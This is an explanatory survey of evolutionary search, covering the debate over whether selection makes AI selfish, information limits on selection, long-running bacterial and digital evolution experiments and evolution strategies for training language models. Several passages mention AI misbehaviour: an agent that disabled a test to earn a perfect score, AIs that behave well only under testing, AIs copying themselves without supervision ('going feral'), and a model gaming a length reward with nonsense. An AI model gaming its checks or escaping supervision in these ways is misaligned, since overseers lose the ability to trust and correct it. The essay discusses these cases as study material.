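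Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that this distinction is crucial. Lewontin's conditions describe selection of every kind, including a breeder's, but Hendrycks's prediction depends on what blind selection usually produces. People have bred many dogs for gentleness and obedience, often by killing or not breeding from the aggressive ones. Boudry and Friederich count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction, and AI systems have so far met that test. They add that AI development also differs from typical biological evolution because firms borrow ideas from one another and engineers can make large changes with some understanding of the likely effects.

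Competition can reward safety. Airlines, for example, compete partly on safety because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators punish carelessness. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI will be harder to control than aircraft, because it has far more uses and engineers understand its workings less well. They also stress that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe, since an army could breed them for lethality, as people have bred dogs to fight.

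Part of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "selfish". Boudry and Friederich mainly discuss an AI that wants to survive or reproduce regardless of what its designers want. Hendrycks's definition also covers an addictive app, which spreads without wanting anything. Market selection could easily favour such an app, but that is weak evidence that market selection would produce an AI determined to survive.

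Boudry and Friederich are right that a selector's preferences can override the usual results of blind selection, as Belyaev's foxes showed. But selection favours whatever the selector measures, which may not be what the selector wants. Garland's mice were one example, and the agent that earned a perfect score by disabling Zhang and colleagues' test was another. A developer who removes every AI that misbehaves under testing may keep some that misbehave only outside the tests.

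Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI would have to be selfish already to hide its selfishness from its selectors, so the argument that it might do so risks being circular. Ofria's organisms may be a counterexample, because they evolved to hide fast replication without any selfish intention. They could do so because the test differed from the environment outside it, where fast replication was still an advantage. Both conditions could hold in a market if products had to pass safety tests before release and then sold better by making users dependent on them. This supports a limited version of Hendrycks's worry, about harmful traits that sell, but not his broader prediction that AIs will seek power for themselves.

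Both sides agree that AIs could become selfish if they copy themselves and compete for resources without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and think it could produce the agents that Hendrycks fears. It may be hard to tell in practice when AIs have gone feral, because people can have partial control over how AIs reproduce. For example, no person approves each new agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but people wrote the rule for choosing parents and can stop the run.

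## Theoretical limits on evolutionary search

The Darwin Gödel Machine and natural selection can each test only a tiny fraction of the possible candidates. Theorists have derived several limits on what such searches can achieve. The formulas for these limits are mostly simple, and the main disagreements are about whether real organisms and programs meet their assumptions.

### How much information selection can add

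A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. If a breeder starts with about a million (2²⁰) different clones and keeps the better half in each generation, one clone will be left after 20 generations. Singling out that one genotype takes 20 bits, or one bit per generation. Keeping only the best quarter supplies two bits per generation, and keeping a fraction f supplies log₂(1/f) bits.

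The geneticist Motoo Kimura reached a similar limit by considering what selection costs. Suppose a gene variant with an advantage s makes up a share p of the population. Its share grows by about sp(1 − p) per generation, while the population's average fitness falls short of the best type's by s(1 − p). Adding up the shortfall from the variant's starting share p₀ until it takes over gives

total cost = ∫ s(1 − p) dt = ∫ dp/p = ln(1/p₀).

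The advantage s cancels out, so a strongly favoured variant costs as much in total as a weakly favoured one. J. B. S. Haldane had found this in the 1950s, and *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) credits Kimura with noticing that the cost equals the information gained. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, measured information by how improbable a result would be by chance, which here gives log₂(1/p₀) bits. The rate of gain is therefore

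H = Lₑ / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 Lₑ bits per generation,

where Lₑ is the shortfall in fitness per generation.

Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, put Lₑ at 0.199, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. This amounts to about 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes, since the start of the Cambrian period 500 million years ago, less than 2 per cent of what the human genome can hold. Kimura derived Lₑ, rather than measuring it, from the hypothesis that evolution minimises the total loss of fitness and from Haldane's estimate that one gene variant replaces another about every 300 generations. According to *Limitations of Darwinian selection in a finite population*, Haldane thought mammals could not replace gene variants much faster than this, but he assumed an infinite population.

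Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates a limit he first published in 1995. If each pair of parents has N offspring on average, a species can gain no more than about log₂(N/2) bits per generation in the long run. That is one bit for four offspring and three bits for 16. Worden counts only information that shows in the phenotype. For example, a population gains one bit when it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed. All traits under selection share this total, so he expects the brain to gain less than one bit per generation. Over two million years, with 20 years per generation, the human brain would gain at most 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes, of new inherited design.

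#### MacKay's model

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay described a model in which selection works much faster. A genome has G sites, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation, and the better half survives. If the sites start random, individuals have G/2 good sites on average, with a standard deviation of √G/2. Keeping the better half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√G. With 100 million sites, the average genome gains about 4,000 good sites in one generation.

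Without recombination, the survivors' descendants would soon be near-copies of a few genomes. Progress would then depend on new mutations, and the gain would fall to about one good site per generation. Recombination keeps the gain near √G by mixing good sites from different parents, which restores the variation that selection uses up.

However, 4,000 more good sites are not 4,000 bits in Kimura's sense, because each site has only gone from a 50 per cent chance of being good to about 50.004 per cent. Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, gives the information in such a small bias as roughly

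(2 / ln 2) × G × (p − ½)²,

where p is now the chance that a site is good. For the first generation this comes to about half a bit. But it grows with the square of the bias, so if the average kept rising at the same pace, the total would be about 46 bits after 10 generations and 4,600 after 100. MacKay's populations therefore do exceed one bit per generation, though not at first.

Worden calls MacKay's assumption that the effects of good sites add up absurd. A chain of reactions in a cell works only if every enzyme in it works, so fitness is more like a product than a sum, and a single factor of zero makes the whole product zero. This objection is strong for mutations that can wreck a protein, but much weaker for traits such as height, which depend on many variants with small effects. Taking logarithms turns small effects that multiply into a sum.

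#### A more general limit

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit that does not require additive fitness:

information gained per generation ≤ kNC.

Here N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. C measures how unequally individuals reproduce and equals one bit when half of them breed. This limit is N times higher than the older ones, but a population can approach it only if selection on each site is weak. If selection is so strong that one variant takes over in a single generation, it supplies only one bit per unit of C, as in the older theories.

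With an effective population of 10,000 and C at 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have undone earlier gains. Population size also affects how much recombination matters. *Recombination dramatically speeds up evolution of finite populations* found a large benefit in finite populations but very little in an effectively infinite one.

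### Copying errors

Selection also has to maintain the information it has gained, because copying introduces errors. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen calculated how long a sequence can be before errors overwhelm selection. Suppose the best sequence has L sites, and each has a chance u of being miscopied. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − u)ᴸ, or about e⁻ᵘᴸ. If the best sequence makes σ copies for every copy that a competitor makes, it will persist only if σe⁻ᵘᴸ is greater than 1, which means

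uL < ln σ.

If the best sequence is ten times as fit as the others and the error rate is 0.001 per site, selection can maintain a sequence of at most ln(10)/0.001, or about 2,300 sites. In a longer sequence, errors build up faster than selection can remove them. A hundredfold advantage only doubles the limit. This makes the origin of life puzzling, because the earliest replicators had no enzymes to correct errors, and a sequence that encoded such an enzyme might have been too long to survive without one.

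The formula treats every error as harmful. If three-quarters of errors make no difference, the limit rises fourfold, to about 9,200 sites. Many RNA sequences fold into the same shape, so selection for a shape can tolerate more errors than selection for one exact sequence.

Recombination can raise the limit much further. Watkins imagines Alice, an imprisoned geneticist who can send messages only by breeding fruit flies. She chooses which flies breed, then releases them, and her colleague Bob catches one and reads its genome. The longest message she can send this way measures how much information selection can put into a single genome.

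In Watkins's model, where the better half of the population breeds, selection can maintain identical copies of a genome only up to about 693 sites long at an error rate (u) of 0.001. The general limit for asexual populations is on the order of (ln N)/u bits. With thorough recombination, the limit is about 0.115/u² bits, or 115,000 bits at the same error rate. Approaching this limit requires a population larger than about 250 and a genome much longer than 40,000 sites, with each site only slightly more likely than chance to be right. Watkins let each child draw its genes from the whole parental population, which is unrealistic. In his simulations with two parents per child, the capacity was somewhat lower.

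These results undermine a well-known argument about mammals. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* describes how Yudkowsky combined Worden's limit of about one bit per generation with a mutation rate of one in 100 million per DNA letter. He concluded that selection could maintain at most 100 million meaningful letters, or 25 megabytes. A later note in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* reports that when Wei Dai simulated the process with recombination, the maintainable information rose with 1/u², as in Watkins's model. If that holds generally, the whole human genome could be meaningful, though selection appears to preserve only a small part of it.

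### Searching in many dimensions

When engineers evolve the weights of a neural network, they search over numbers instead of letters. Evolution strategies change all the weights slightly at random and move towards the changes that score best. In effect, they estimate the gradient g, which lists how steeply the score rises with each of the network's D parameters.

In one version, the program picks a random direction ε, whose D components have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It takes a small step forwards and a small step backwards, and the difference in score gives the slope in that direction, g·ε. Its estimate of the gradient is

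ĝ = (g·ε)ε.

Averaged over many directions, this equals the true gradient. But a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly always almost perpendicular to the gradient, so a single estimate is mostly noise. Its expected squared error is

E|ĝ − g|² = (D + 1)|g|²,

and averaging n estimates divides the error by n. With a million parameters and 1,000 estimates, the noise is still about 32 times as long as the gradient. It takes about a million estimates to make them equal. Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, calculates all million slopes at once for a few times the cost of scoring the network.

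This comparison can be too pessimistic, because noise does no harm in directions that don't affect the score. Suppose the score curves equally in r directions and is flat in all the others. With the best step size, the expected improvement from one random estimate is 1/(r + 2) of the improvement from the exact gradient. If r is 100, each step makes about a hundredth as much progress, whether the network has a million parameters or a billion. The number r is the search's effective dimension. Sadhika Malladi and colleagues used an argument of this kind in 2023 to explain how random perturbations could fine-tune large language models. A network that has already learned a lot may have a low effective dimension for a new task, but an untrained one may not.

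The parameters that don't affect the score still drift at random. This doesn't harm the search, but those parameters could affect what an agent does in new conditions. A low effective dimension may therefore make the search faster while leaving more of the agent's behaviour to chance.

Exact gradients can be computed only if the score changes smoothly with the parameters and the program can trace how each parameter affects it. Random perturbation needs only the scores, so it can work on a physical robot or a program that nobody can differentiate.

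### Crossing valleys

According to *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, a population that starts from a random genome of L sites in the most rugged version of the NK model gets stuck after about ln(3L − 1) beneficial mutations. For a bacterium with five million sites, that is about 17, so only one site in 300,000 has changed.

To go further, the population has to pass through less fit genotypes. Suppose a new ability requires several mutations in a fixed order, and each intermediate type has a disadvantage s. If μ is the rate of each mutation, a harmful mutant leaves about 1/s descendants before its line dies out, counting itself, so the chance that one of them acquires the next mutation is about μ/s. When the full combination appears, with an advantage b, it has a chance of about 2b of spreading. With m harmful intermediates, the waiting time is roughly

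T = (s/μ)ᵐ / (2bNμ).

An example is a population of a million asexual individuals with a mutation rate of one in a million. If each intermediate has a 1 per cent disadvantage and the finished combination has a 5 per cent advantage, each harmful step multiplies the wait for that combination by 10,000.

| Intermediate steps | Wait if each is harmful (generations) | Wait if each is neutral (generations) |
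|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 100,000 | A few thousand |
| 2 | 1 billion | Tens of thousands |

Neutral steps are much faster because selection does not remove the intermediate mutants. Most of their lines still die out by chance, but a few grow large enough to acquire the next mutation. Let q be the chance that a new mutant eventually leads to success. For the finished combination, q is 2b, and for each neutral step before it,

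q = √(2μ × q of the next step).

Geneticists call this stochastic tunnelling because the intermediates never need to take over the population. Millhouse and colleagues list the ability to exploit neutral evolution among nature's advantages over evolutionary algorithms. Many of these algorithms encode solutions so directly that few mutations are neutral.

Changes in the environment and learning during an animal's life can also turn a fitness valley into a slope. Recombination is less dependable because it can break up the necessary mutations as well as bring them together. So although it greatly raises the information limits, it may slow a population down when only a particular combination of mutations is useful.

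### The cost of scoring candidates

Natural selection needs no separate step to measure fitness, because living and reproducing are the test. A computer has to run every candidate. A million runs on one machine take about 12 days if each lasts a second, and 114 years if each lasts an hour. Running candidates in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the amount of computing.

Hledík and colleagues note that the number of fitness evaluations may be a better measure of the resources a genetic algorithm uses than variation in fitness. They also note that selecting too strongly speeds up the search at first but slows it later, because the population loses variety. Devoting all the resources to the few best candidates can therefore be a mistake.

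Long tasks often give little feedback. If only one candidate in 1,000 succeeds and the score records only success or failure, each trial supplies about 0.011 bits on average. Until one succeeds, all candidates score the same, so selection cannot favour any of them. Scores can also be noisy. An engineer needs about 800 trials of each agent to distinguish one that succeeds 55 per cent of the time from one that succeeds 50 per cent of the time. If each trial takes an hour, comparing the two takes about 1,600 hours of computing.

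An engineer can reward partial success, but Toffoli's camera example showed that this may require already knowing how to solve the problem. Toffoli argues that arms races sometimes remove this difficulty in nature. When a tree grows taller and captures more light, its descendants spread and the forest becomes taller, so a tree must then grow even taller to gain the same advantage. The height needed rises only as fast as the trees do, so it doesn't suddenly move out of reach.

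Some programs create a similar sequence of challenges. At the workshop that Millhouse and colleagues describe, the computer scientist Ken Stanley presented a simulation in which mazes evolved alongside agents that solved them. An agent could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one agent solved it. Stanley capped the number of agents that could reproduce by solving any one maze, so they could not all rely on the easiest. Both populations became more complex and varied. But the task was always a maze, so agents could not face a different kind of problem.

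### No-free-lunch theorems

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published theorems that seem to limit every kind of search. If three candidates can each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible ways to assign the scores. A program that tests any two candidates finds a 1 in six of those eight cases. Using the first score to choose the second candidate does not help, because if all eight cases count equally, the first score carries no information about the others.

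Averaged over every possible assignment of scores to candidates, all search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well, even on large problems. For example, a program that always moves towards lower scores does as well on average as one that always moves towards higher scores.

The no-free-lunch theorems show that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible assignment of scores to genotypes. No method is therefore best for every problem, and one that does better than average on some must do worse on others. Evolution may still do better than guessing on the problems organisms face, because a small mutation often leaves an animal much as it was, whereas similar genotypes have unrelated scores in almost all the assignments being averaged. The theorems also measure only the number of candidates tested, not the computing time needed to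 choose them.

In 2002 the intelligent-design advocate William Dembski used the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that Darwinian evolution could not explain complex organisms. Wolpert responded that Dembski's argument was too imprecise for the theorems to support it. Much of the helpful structure in fitness landscapes comes from ordinary physics and chemistry. For example, a slightly longer leg usually works much like the original. The original theorems also assume that each candidate has a fixed score, whereas in an arms race the score depends on the competitors. Wolpert and Macready later showed that some search methods can be better than others overall when candidates compete.

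### How self-organisation changes the limits

Development can let a population avoid some valleys. Suppose a running animal would benefit from longer legs, but lengthening only one, two or three of them would make it clumsy. If a separate gene controlled each leg, the population would have to pass through three harmful intermediates, which would take about 10 trillion generations with the numbers used above. If the same growth process builds all four legs, one mutation to that process can lengthen them together without any planning, and the expected wait falls to about ten generations.

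Shared processes can also lower the effective dimension of a search. If ten developmental settings control 1,000 traits, evolution needs to adjust only ten numbers, but most combinations of traits are then impossible until development itself changes. The butterflies that never evolved one black and one gold eyespot show how this can happen in practice. Similarly, a developmental program of 100 bits can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ different networks. If a network has 1,000 connections that can each be on or off, that is at most about one in 10²⁷¹ of the possible networks.

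Whether that matters depends on which networks are useful. The no-free-lunch theorems also imply that no developmental bias can help on every possible problem. For example, a bias towards matching legs helps a runner but would hinder an animal that needed one enormous claw.

Self-organisation changes how much information selection has to supply, though it does not break the information limits. Hledík and colleagues measure information in the phenotype by comparing evolved forms with the forms that would arise without selection. If one random genotype in four develops a certain behaviour, selection needs to supply only two bits to make that behaviour universal. If only one in ten billion does, selection needs to supply about 33 bits, even if the behaviour is no more complicated. The simplicity bias in many genotype-phenotype maps therefore means that selection needs to supply little information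 to specify some forms and a great deal to specify others.

The same reasoning applies to goals, although nobody has measured how often random genotypes produce particular ones. An animal could evolve to seek light in relatively few generations if its developing nervous system readily connects light sensors to muscles. A goal that requires a rare arrangement of neurons would take much longer to evolve, even if it were more useful. Under-determination is the extreme case, in which two goals are equally fit and selection supplies no bits to decide between them, however large the population or long the search. A more powerful search would not help unless it also put the agents in situations where the two goals led to different scores.

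## How evolutionary search has performed at scale

A long evolutionary search may run short of useful variants, informative scores, new problems to solve or computing power. Having plenty of one does little to make up for running out of another. Experiments on bacteria, digital organisms and large neural networks have now run long enough, or at a large enough scale, to show which runs out first.

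### Bacteria after 75,000 generations

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single strain. Every day, researchers move 1 per cent of each culture into fresh broth, where the cells multiply a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations before the glucose runs out. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them later, which lets them make bacteria compete with their ancestors and measure fitness as the ratio of the two growth rates. The populations have now passed 75,000 generations.

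In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski asked whether fitness was approaching a ceiling. Over 50,000 generations, a curve that levels off fitted the measurements less well than a power law,

w = (1 + bt)ᵃ,

where w is fitness relative to the ancestor, t is the number of generations, a is about 0.095 and b is about 0.005. A power law fitted to the first 20,000 generations also predicted the later ones well. The curve never stops rising, but it becomes very slow. Fitness reaches 1.5 after about 14,000 generations and would reach 2 only after nearly 300,000. There may still be a ceiling far above the present level, since no bacterium can divide infinitely fast.

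These populations have accumulated many more beneficial mutations than the most rugged version of the NK model would allow, in which a bacterium gets stuck after about 17. After 20,000 generations, Jeffrey Barrick and colleagues found 45 mutations in a cell from one population and argued that most of them were beneficial. Real fitness landscapes must therefore be much smoother than the ones in that version of the model.

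Major innovations have been rare. The broth has always contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. Only one population has evolved the ability to eat it in these conditions, after about 31,500 generations. Zachary Blount and colleagues revived earlier frozen cells from this population and let them evolve again. Some of the later samples produced new citrate-eaters, but the original ancestor did not, so the population must first have acquired one or more mutations that made the ability easier to evolve. The key later mutation duplicated a stretch of DNA, which placed a gene for a citrate transporter beside a switch that works in oxygen.

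Citrate-eaters were slow to appear because the right combination of mutations was scarce, as we would expect from the formula for crossing fitness valleys. Single mutations were plentiful. Each culture gains about 500 million cells a day. With a genome of 4.6 million letters and roughly one error per ten billion letters copied, that is about 230,000 new mutations a day, enough to produce every possible single-letter change about once every two months. Most new mutations disappear at the next transfer, but each single-letter change would have arisen dozens of times before citrate-eaters appeared.

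The conditions of Lenski's experiment also made citrate use rarer than it had to be. The bacteria get fresh glucose every day, so a cell that is slightly able to use citrate gains little from it. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich kept *E. coli* in citrate long after its other food had run out and obtained 46 independent citrate-eating mutants, some within about a dozen generations and the rest within about 100.

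### Digital worlds

#### From Tierra to Avida

The ecologist Thomas Ray created Tierra around 1990 by putting a single hand-written, self-copying program into a virtual computer that made random errors. Parasites soon evolved that had lost almost half their code and used a neighbour's copying instructions instead. Some hosts became immune, and others made parasites copy the host's code. Programs about a quarter as long as the original also evolved.

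Channon and Damper, in *Perpetuating evolutionary emergence*, argue that Tierra's results were less impressive than they looked. Its programs find pieces of code by searching for four-bit patterns. Changing one bit in one pattern turns the original program into a parasite, and changing one bit in another pattern produces a host that exploits parasites. Larger programs would need longer patterns, which random changes are much less likely to arrive at. Channon and Damper had built a rival system, but their analysis would explain why Tierra stopped producing new kinds of behaviour.

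Most changes to computer code break it, so its fitness landscape is very rugged. Channon and Damper note elsewhere that on a completely random landscape, each improvement takes about twice as long to find as the one before. The twentieth would therefore take about half a million times as long as the first. In Tierra, useful variation seems to have run out before search times grew that long.

A 2003 experiment in Avida by Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues showed how much the scores matter. Digital organisms earned extra processing time for performing logical operations on numbers. The hardest operation, "equals", compares two numbers bit by bit. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations were also rewarded, but in none of 50 when it was the only one rewarded. Mutation could produce the necessary parts in both cases, but only the graded rewards helped selection accumulate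 them.

#### Measuring open-ended evolution

Researchers call evolution open-ended if it keeps producing new adaptations or greater complexity. In the 1990s Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and colleagues proposed a test for this. They give each component, such as a gene, a counter, called its activity, that rises for as long as the component persists. They also run a "shadow" version of the world in which individuals live and die at random, and treat a component as significant only if it persists longer than it would there. Evolution counts as unbounded if significant new components keep appearing and either their number or their average activity keeps growing. The fossil record passed this test, but the early digital worlds the group examined did not.

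Channon's Geb was the first artificial world to pass a statistical test for unbounded evolution. Its organisms move around a grid, controlled by neural networks that Channon and Damper deliberately prevented from learning. Agents in an earlier simulation, PolyWorld, fled, foraged and fought back, but they could learn, so it was unclear how much of this behaviour had evolved. The first successful species in Geb turned in tight circles while trying to fight and mate at the same time. Its members used signals from their neighbours to keep moving. Other organisms later evolved ways to overcome them.

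The test shows that components persist because of selection, not that they do anything interesting, so a world can pass it without producing anything like an animal. In 2019 Channon reported runs lasting years, with billions of reproductions. Complexity levelled off when he enlarged only the population or only the maximum size of the networks. When he enlarged both, it kept rising, but only logarithmically. Each tenfold increase in both added about the same amount of complexity, so even large increases in computing power would add little.

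Recent systems are designed to keep supplying new problems. In 2019 Rui Wang, Joel Lehman and colleagues introduced POET, which creates obstacle courses while training simulated two-legged walkers to cross them. Walkers can move between courses, and POET solved some courses that the same training method could not solve from scratch. OMNI-EPIC, which Maxence Faldor and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses language models to write new tasks as computer code and to judge whether they are interestingly different from earlier ones. It can create a much wider range of tasks than POET, but its standard for what is interesting comes from people.

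At the workshop that Millhouse and colleagues describe, Ken Stanley, one of POET's creators, said that researchers have often measured diversity because interestingness is harder to define. He also thought a major limitation was the kind of environment people could simulate. The results so far support him. A system that has solved the problem of useful variation, as Geb partly has, still needs a world in which new abilities create further opportunities.

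### Evolving the weights of neural networks

Engineers usually just want a network to do well at a task they have chosen. In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI showed that evolution strategies could train networks to play Atari games and control simulated bodies. With 1,440 processor cores, they taught a simulated humanoid to walk in about ten minutes. On Atari, evolution strategies performed comparably to a standard reinforcement-learning method but needed three to ten times as much game experience. The same year, Felipe Such and colleagues at Uber used a genetic algorithm with mutation but no crossover to evolve networks with about four million parameters. The algorithm was competitive with established methods on several games, but random search also beat those methods on a few, which suggests that those few games were easier than they had seemed.

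#### Thirty copies of a language model

Few researchers expected evolutionary search to work on language models, which have billions of parameters. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tried it on seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each update, they made 30 copies of the model, added small random changes to every weight, and scored the copies. Their main task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 19 from 2, 5 and 7.

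They compared this with reinforcement learning, including a method called GRPO. In GRPO, a model answers each question several times, and gradient descent makes its better answers more likely. Evolution strategies did better on all seven models when both methods had the same number of training evaluations. They raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen model tested from 31 to 67 per cent, while GRPO raised it to 54 per cent. On average, evolution strategies improved accuracy by 36 percentage points and GRPO by 21.

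In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for giving answers of about the same length as the shortest correct one. The reward did not depend on whether the answer was right. When trained with GRPO, the model sometimes learned to write short strings of nonsense unless the researchers penalised it for departing too far from the original model. When trained with evolution strategies, it did not, even without the penalty. This may be because, with evolution strategies, a high score helps only if many nearby sets of weights also score well, but the experiment did not test that explanation. The experiment covered one model and one simple reward, so it is weak evidence that evolution strategies generally produce the goals that designers want.

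#### What happened in later comparisons

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two small models and four tasks. GRPO did better in seven of the eight model-task pairs. Two of the pairs overlap with the earlier study. The table shows the percentage of Countdown problems solved.

| Model | Study | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
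|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2 | 37.6 |

In the later study, evolution strategies performed about as well as before on the Llama model and better on the Qwen model. The main change is that GRPO scored much higher. The two groups used different software and settings, and the later one reported peak accuracy, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, much of the original advantage of evolution strategies seems to have come from a weak GRPO baseline. Abdi and colleagues say that the two methods were within 3 to 4 points of each other, but in their own results the gap for Llama on Countdown is more than 22 points.

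They also found that a model trained by evolution strategies lost some of its earlier ability. Its Countdown score had almost stopped improving after about 200 updates, but its accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning kept falling and ended about 10 per cent below its best level. The model trained by GRPO stayed fairly stable.

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) found that evolution strategies beat GRPO on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, on all four of their tasks after 300 updates and on three of the four after 100. They also trained the model on the four tasks in turn, with 100 updates for each. With evolution strategies, its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent, while with GRPO it rose slightly. On an instruction-following test, its score rose by 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell by 1.3 with GRPO.

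The likely explanation is the random drift in weights that have little effect on the score. If an update moves most weights at random, the expected total distance is

distance = α√(dT/N),

where α is the step size, d is the number of parameters, T is the number of updates and N is the number of copies. For Hoy and colleagues, α was 0.00075, d was about 4 billion and N was 30. The formula gives a distance of 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. Nearly all the movement was therefore what we would expect from chance, although the small remainder was enough to improve the model as much as GRPO did. GRPO moved the weights only about a hundredth as far.

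The two methods produced models with similar scores on the trained tasks but different weights, and the models behaved differently on tests not used in training. The scores on the trained tasks therefore under-determined both the weights and the behaviour. More copies per update would reduce the drift, but each extra copy requires another round of evaluation.

#### How can thirty copies be enough?

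With 30 copies of a model that has 7 billion parameters, the random part of an update is about 15,000 times as long as the useful part. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found that the model kept improving even though, for much of the training, all 30 copies scored worse than the model they came from.

For example, suppose a model solves 600 of 800 problems, and any random change of a certain size damages it. Copies with random changes of that size solve about 560. Some solve 563 because their changes happen to point in a slightly better direction, and others solve 557. The update compares the copies only with one another. It moves the model towards the better ones and away from the worse ones, in a step much smaller than the changes that produced the copies.

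With the settings that Dailey and colleagues used for language models, the update is about one-eleventh as long as each random change. If damage grows with the square of the distance, it falls from 40 problems to about a third of a problem. The useful movement falls only by half, because the 30 copies' changes add up in the useful direction and mostly cancel in the others. If the copies' scores typically differ from their average by 3 problems, the expected gain is about 1.5 problems, minus the third of a problem lost to damage.

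Smaller random changes produced some copies that beat the original, but training was slower because the differences between the copies' scores were harder to distinguish from noise. Moving only towards the best of the 30 copies also worked less well than combining them all.

Despite its name, this method has little in common with natural selection. No copy survives or reproduces, and even the worst copies help determine the next model. The method's success is therefore weak evidence about what a population of competing agents could achieve.

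### Why starting from nothing is harder

The Qwen2.5 models had already learned from as many as 18 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) through backpropagation. They could read the question, do arithmetic and sometimes produce a correct answer. A small change to the weights could make these abilities more reliable, much as a small inherited difference can change the burrow of a mouse that already knows how to dig. *Neural Thickets* (2026) makes the related claim that small changes to a model's pretrained weights can produce many versions that are good at particular tasks.

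Scores that record only success or failure are a problem here too. According to *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), two altered copies of a model often get the same number of answers right, especially if the model solves almost none or almost all of the problems. Below a certain population size, a typical update therefore contains no useful direction, and training fails. A score that measures how close the model came to each correct word avoids this, even with one pair of copies. Fine-tuning is often limited by the information in the score rather than by the number of parameters.

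An untrained network has no useful abilities to adjust, so many more of its parameters matter. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) made very large populations practical by simplifying the random changes to each copy of the network. A network stores most of its weights in matrices. Changing every entry of a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns independently takes about 16.8 million random numbers per copy. Their method, EGGROLL, can instead multiply one random column by one random row, which takes 8,192 random numbers. This restricts how each copy can change, but the combined update from many copies can change the matrix in any direction. EGGROLL made training with large populations about a hundred times faster for models with a billion parameters.

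EGGROLL also worked for fine-tuning. A model with 14 billion parameters was tested on mathematics problems from a 2025 competition, and its score rose from 7 to 33 per cent after 12 hours of fine-tuning on 32 processors. GRPO needed too much memory to train a model of that size, so there was no GRPO result for comparison.

Sarkar and colleagues then showed that evolutionary search can train a small language model from scratch, but not that it is competitive. They used up to 1,048,576 copies per update, and the model's weights were all whole numbers, which makes ordinary backpropagation difficult. The best version needed 3.40 bits to predict each byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a conventional model of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation. However, it took about 180 times as much processor time, and the conventional model was trained with a plain form of gradient descent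 that usually suits such models poorly. Neither result is good, since file compressors such as gzip need only about 3 bits per byte for English text.

Larger models need more random trials, as the formula for the estimation error implies, and each trial also takes more computation. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) point out in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* that the computation per update therefore grows with the square of the model's size, so a model a thousand times larger needs a million times as much.

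Chaubard and colleagues split the network into parts that learn from different kinds of text and are scored separately, so that random changes in one part do not obscure the effects of changes in another. With about 8.4 million parameters and 150 hours of processor time, a network split in two reached an error of 1.76, where lower is better. Undivided networks reached between 2.00 and 2.11, and the researchers' own version of EGGROLL reached 2.21. Using 1,024 random trials per update instead of 64 did not help the undivided network, because it left time for fewer updates. One drawback of splitting is that the parts cannot learn shared features together. Splitting the network thus helped more than adding trials, but compute is still the main limit on training from scratch.

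### The cost of repeating evolution

Evolution did produce intelligence from nothing, so one could in principle build an intelligent machine by repeating the process on a computer. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing this would take. She multiplied three rough figures for the period since nervous systems appeared:

10²¹ animals alive at a time × 10⁴ operations per second in each × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ operations.

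The figure of 10⁴ is low because most animals are tiny, such as nematode worms. Cotra used the result as one of several "anchors" for forecasting AI and gave it a weight of 10 per cent.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Cotra's figure is 200 trillion times larger. If training compute quadrupled every year, closing that gap would take about 24 years, but limits on electricity and money could stop the growth long before then.

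The estimate could be too high, because most of those 10²¹ animals were under little selection for intelligence, and an engineer could choose which ones to breed or start with a better learning method. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that biology and AI research use computing in such different ways that the figure is almost useless for predicting when AI will arrive. Language models trained by backpropagation support part of this objection, since they have acquired many abilities with a tiny fraction of 10⁴¹ operations.

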